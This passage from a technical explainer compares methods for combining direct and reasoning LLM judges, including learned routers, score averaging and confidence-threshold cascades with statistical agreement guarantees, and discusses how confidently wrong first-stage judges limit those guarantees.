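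| Judge | RACER | M-IRT | RouteLLM-MF | RouterBench-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.2 (3.6) | 71.6 (3.4) | 69.4 (3.8) | 71.3 (2.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8 (3.4) | 84.3 (2.7) | 84.7 (3.4) | 84.1 (2.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.0 (3.9) | 88.9 (3.4) | 88.2 (4.1) | 86.8 (2.6) |

RACER beat the next-best method by 0.6 to 1.1 points. At 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, it also used more of the budget than that method, which may explain part of its lead. The comparison at 4 billion parameters is fairer because RACER and RouteLLM-MF used the same amount. RACER scored 1.1 points higher there.

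Planning for bad cases can make a router less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the router on WildGuardMix that guarded only against higher costs, it stayed within budget on OffsetBias but was less accurate than the ordinary router. They warn that a router that prepares for very large shifts may use too little reasoning.

### Averaging the two scores

Chegini and colleagues averaged the direct and reasoned scores with equal weight. On CovidQA, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 70.6% with reasoned scores alone to 79.2%.

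The average restores some of the detail that reasoning removes. If a reasoned score is always 0 or 1 and the direct score is d, the average is

reasoned "yes": 0.5 + d/2

reasoned "no": d/2

Every item that the reasoning judge flags still ranks above every item that it clears, but the direct score now orders the items within each group. In the earlier imaginary example, the reasoning judge gave 80 unsafe and 15 safe items the same score of 0.99, and the limit was 10 false alarms. If just five of those safe items have lower direct scores than all 80 unsafe ones, a threshold set just above those five catches every unsafe item with only 10 false alarms.

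Across the six collections of made-up claims, the average matched or beat the better of the two modes on both accuracy and recall at 1%. This is useful because the better mode varied between collections, and a developer may not know in advance which one suits new data. Averaging may help less with safety labels, where reasoning reduced recall more. In the formula above, the direct score also can't move a confident false alarm below an item that the reasoning judge cleared.

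Averaging takes little more compute than a reasoned verdict alone, since the direct score needs only one extra step after the judge has read the prompt. It is a sensible choice for a developer who already uses reasoning on every item. In a cascade, the developer can average the two scores for each item that reaches the second stage, as Anthropic does with its probe and classifier.

### Escalation with a guaranteed level of agreement

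A developer may want a guarantee that, for example, at least 85% of the verdicts a cascade accepts agree with people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set confidence thresholds that provide such a guarantee. Their cascade compared pairs of answers using Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. Each judge gave a verdict only if its confidence reached its threshold, and otherwise passed the pair on. If GPT-4's confidence was also below its threshold, the system gave no verdict.

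The method needs a few hundred human-labelled pairs, usually 500. It starts from a very high threshold, counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it, and calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops when the bound exceeds the allowed rate.

| Pairs above the threshold | Disagreements | Observed rate | 90% upper bound | Allowed: 15% |
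|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 10% | about 13% | Pass |
| 300 | 39 | 13% | about 16% | Fail |

In this made-up example, the developer keeps the first threshold. The second looks acceptable at 13%, but with only 300 pairs the true rate could easily be above 15%. The guarantee is also probabilistic. If the developer repeated the procedure with new labelled pairs, at least 90% of the repetitions should produce thresholds that meet the target.

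On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the cascade met the 85% target in 91.0% of 1,000 runs. It judged 63.2% of the pairs, and GPT-4 gave 17.5% of those verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people 77.8% of the time. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts when its stated probability was at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of runs, because GPT-4 was overconfident.

The cascade was more expensive than it appears from these results, because Jung and colleagues ran each judge five times, with different example verdicts in the prompt, to measure confidence. This cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one run per judge, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much as GPT-4 and still judged 60.9% of the pairs.

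Their cascade escalates to larger models, and they didn't test reasoning, but the same procedure works if the second judge is a reasoning one. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the idea to choices among several answers. Its method first makes a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer, then picks one if it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or escalates.

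### When the first judge is confidently wrong

Sending only low-confidence verdicts to a second judge can't correct confident mistakes, because the second judge never receives them. The guarantee limits only the average rate of these mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 accepted verdicts are wrong, the system meets a 15% limit even if most of the errors concern the same subject. And if the first judge makes more confident mistakes on new items than it did on the labelled ones, the error rate can exceed the limit without any visible sign.

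Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tested the original method with newer judges, including Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. The method should have met the 85% target in at least 90% of runs, but it did so in 37% to 91%, depending on the dataset and the cascade. They attribute the shortfall to the assumption that higher confidence means fewer errors. But the procedure stops at the first failed test, so a poor ranking alone should only make the system abstain more. Differences in the data or the implementation may also have contributed.

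Their remedy is a small neural network that learns to rank the judge's right verdicts above its wrong ones. It raised the success rate in all eight settings, but the rate reached 90% only in the two where the original method had already reached it.

One known source of confident mistakes is the order of the answers. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.15 when it comes second. Asked only once, the judge looks certain. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, average the two probabilities, which gives 0.55 here, and treat the pair as doubtful. They choose the loosest threshold at which the labelled pairs satisfy

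wrong verdicts ≤ allowed rate × accepted verdicts − 1

With an allowed error rate of 10% and 500 accepted verdicts, at most 49 may be wrong. This limit is less strict than the one in *Trust or Escalate*, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over many sets of labelled pairs, while the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* holds for 90% of such sets.

On MT-Bench, accepting verdicts with at least 90% confidence gave error rates of 18% to 25%. SCOPE kept the average error just below 10%, but judged only 25% of the pairs with Qwen2.5-7B and 54% with Llama-3.1-70B. It needs access to token probabilities, and it does not detect when a judge prefers the wrong answer in both orders.

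When the judge lacks a fact, the second stage can supply evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, August 2026) tested this with judges that decided whether answers to factual questions were correct. If the first verdict was doubtful, the system searched the web and asked the judge again, and if the second was also doubtful, it abstained. With a 20% error limit, Qwen3-8B could judge 7% of answers to Natural Questions without the search and 82% with it. With a 5% limit, the system accepted verdicts on at most 21% of answers in any test, so people would still have to judge most of them.

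The search can't help when the judge assigns high confidence to a false answer, because the system then accepts the first verdict without searching. A router is less exposed to this problem because it is trained on labelled results, so it can send a type of item to the reasoning judge even if the direct judge always has high confidence on it. Averaging can't miss an item that needs reasoning, but it requires reasoning about every item.

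In a cascade, a developer can also send a small random share of the confident verdicts to the second judge. If a reasoned verdict costs 20 units, checking 1% of items adds 0.2 units to the average cost per item. If one in ten confident verdicts is wrong, 200 checks would include about 20 mistakes, and the second judge would reveal the ones it doesn't also make.
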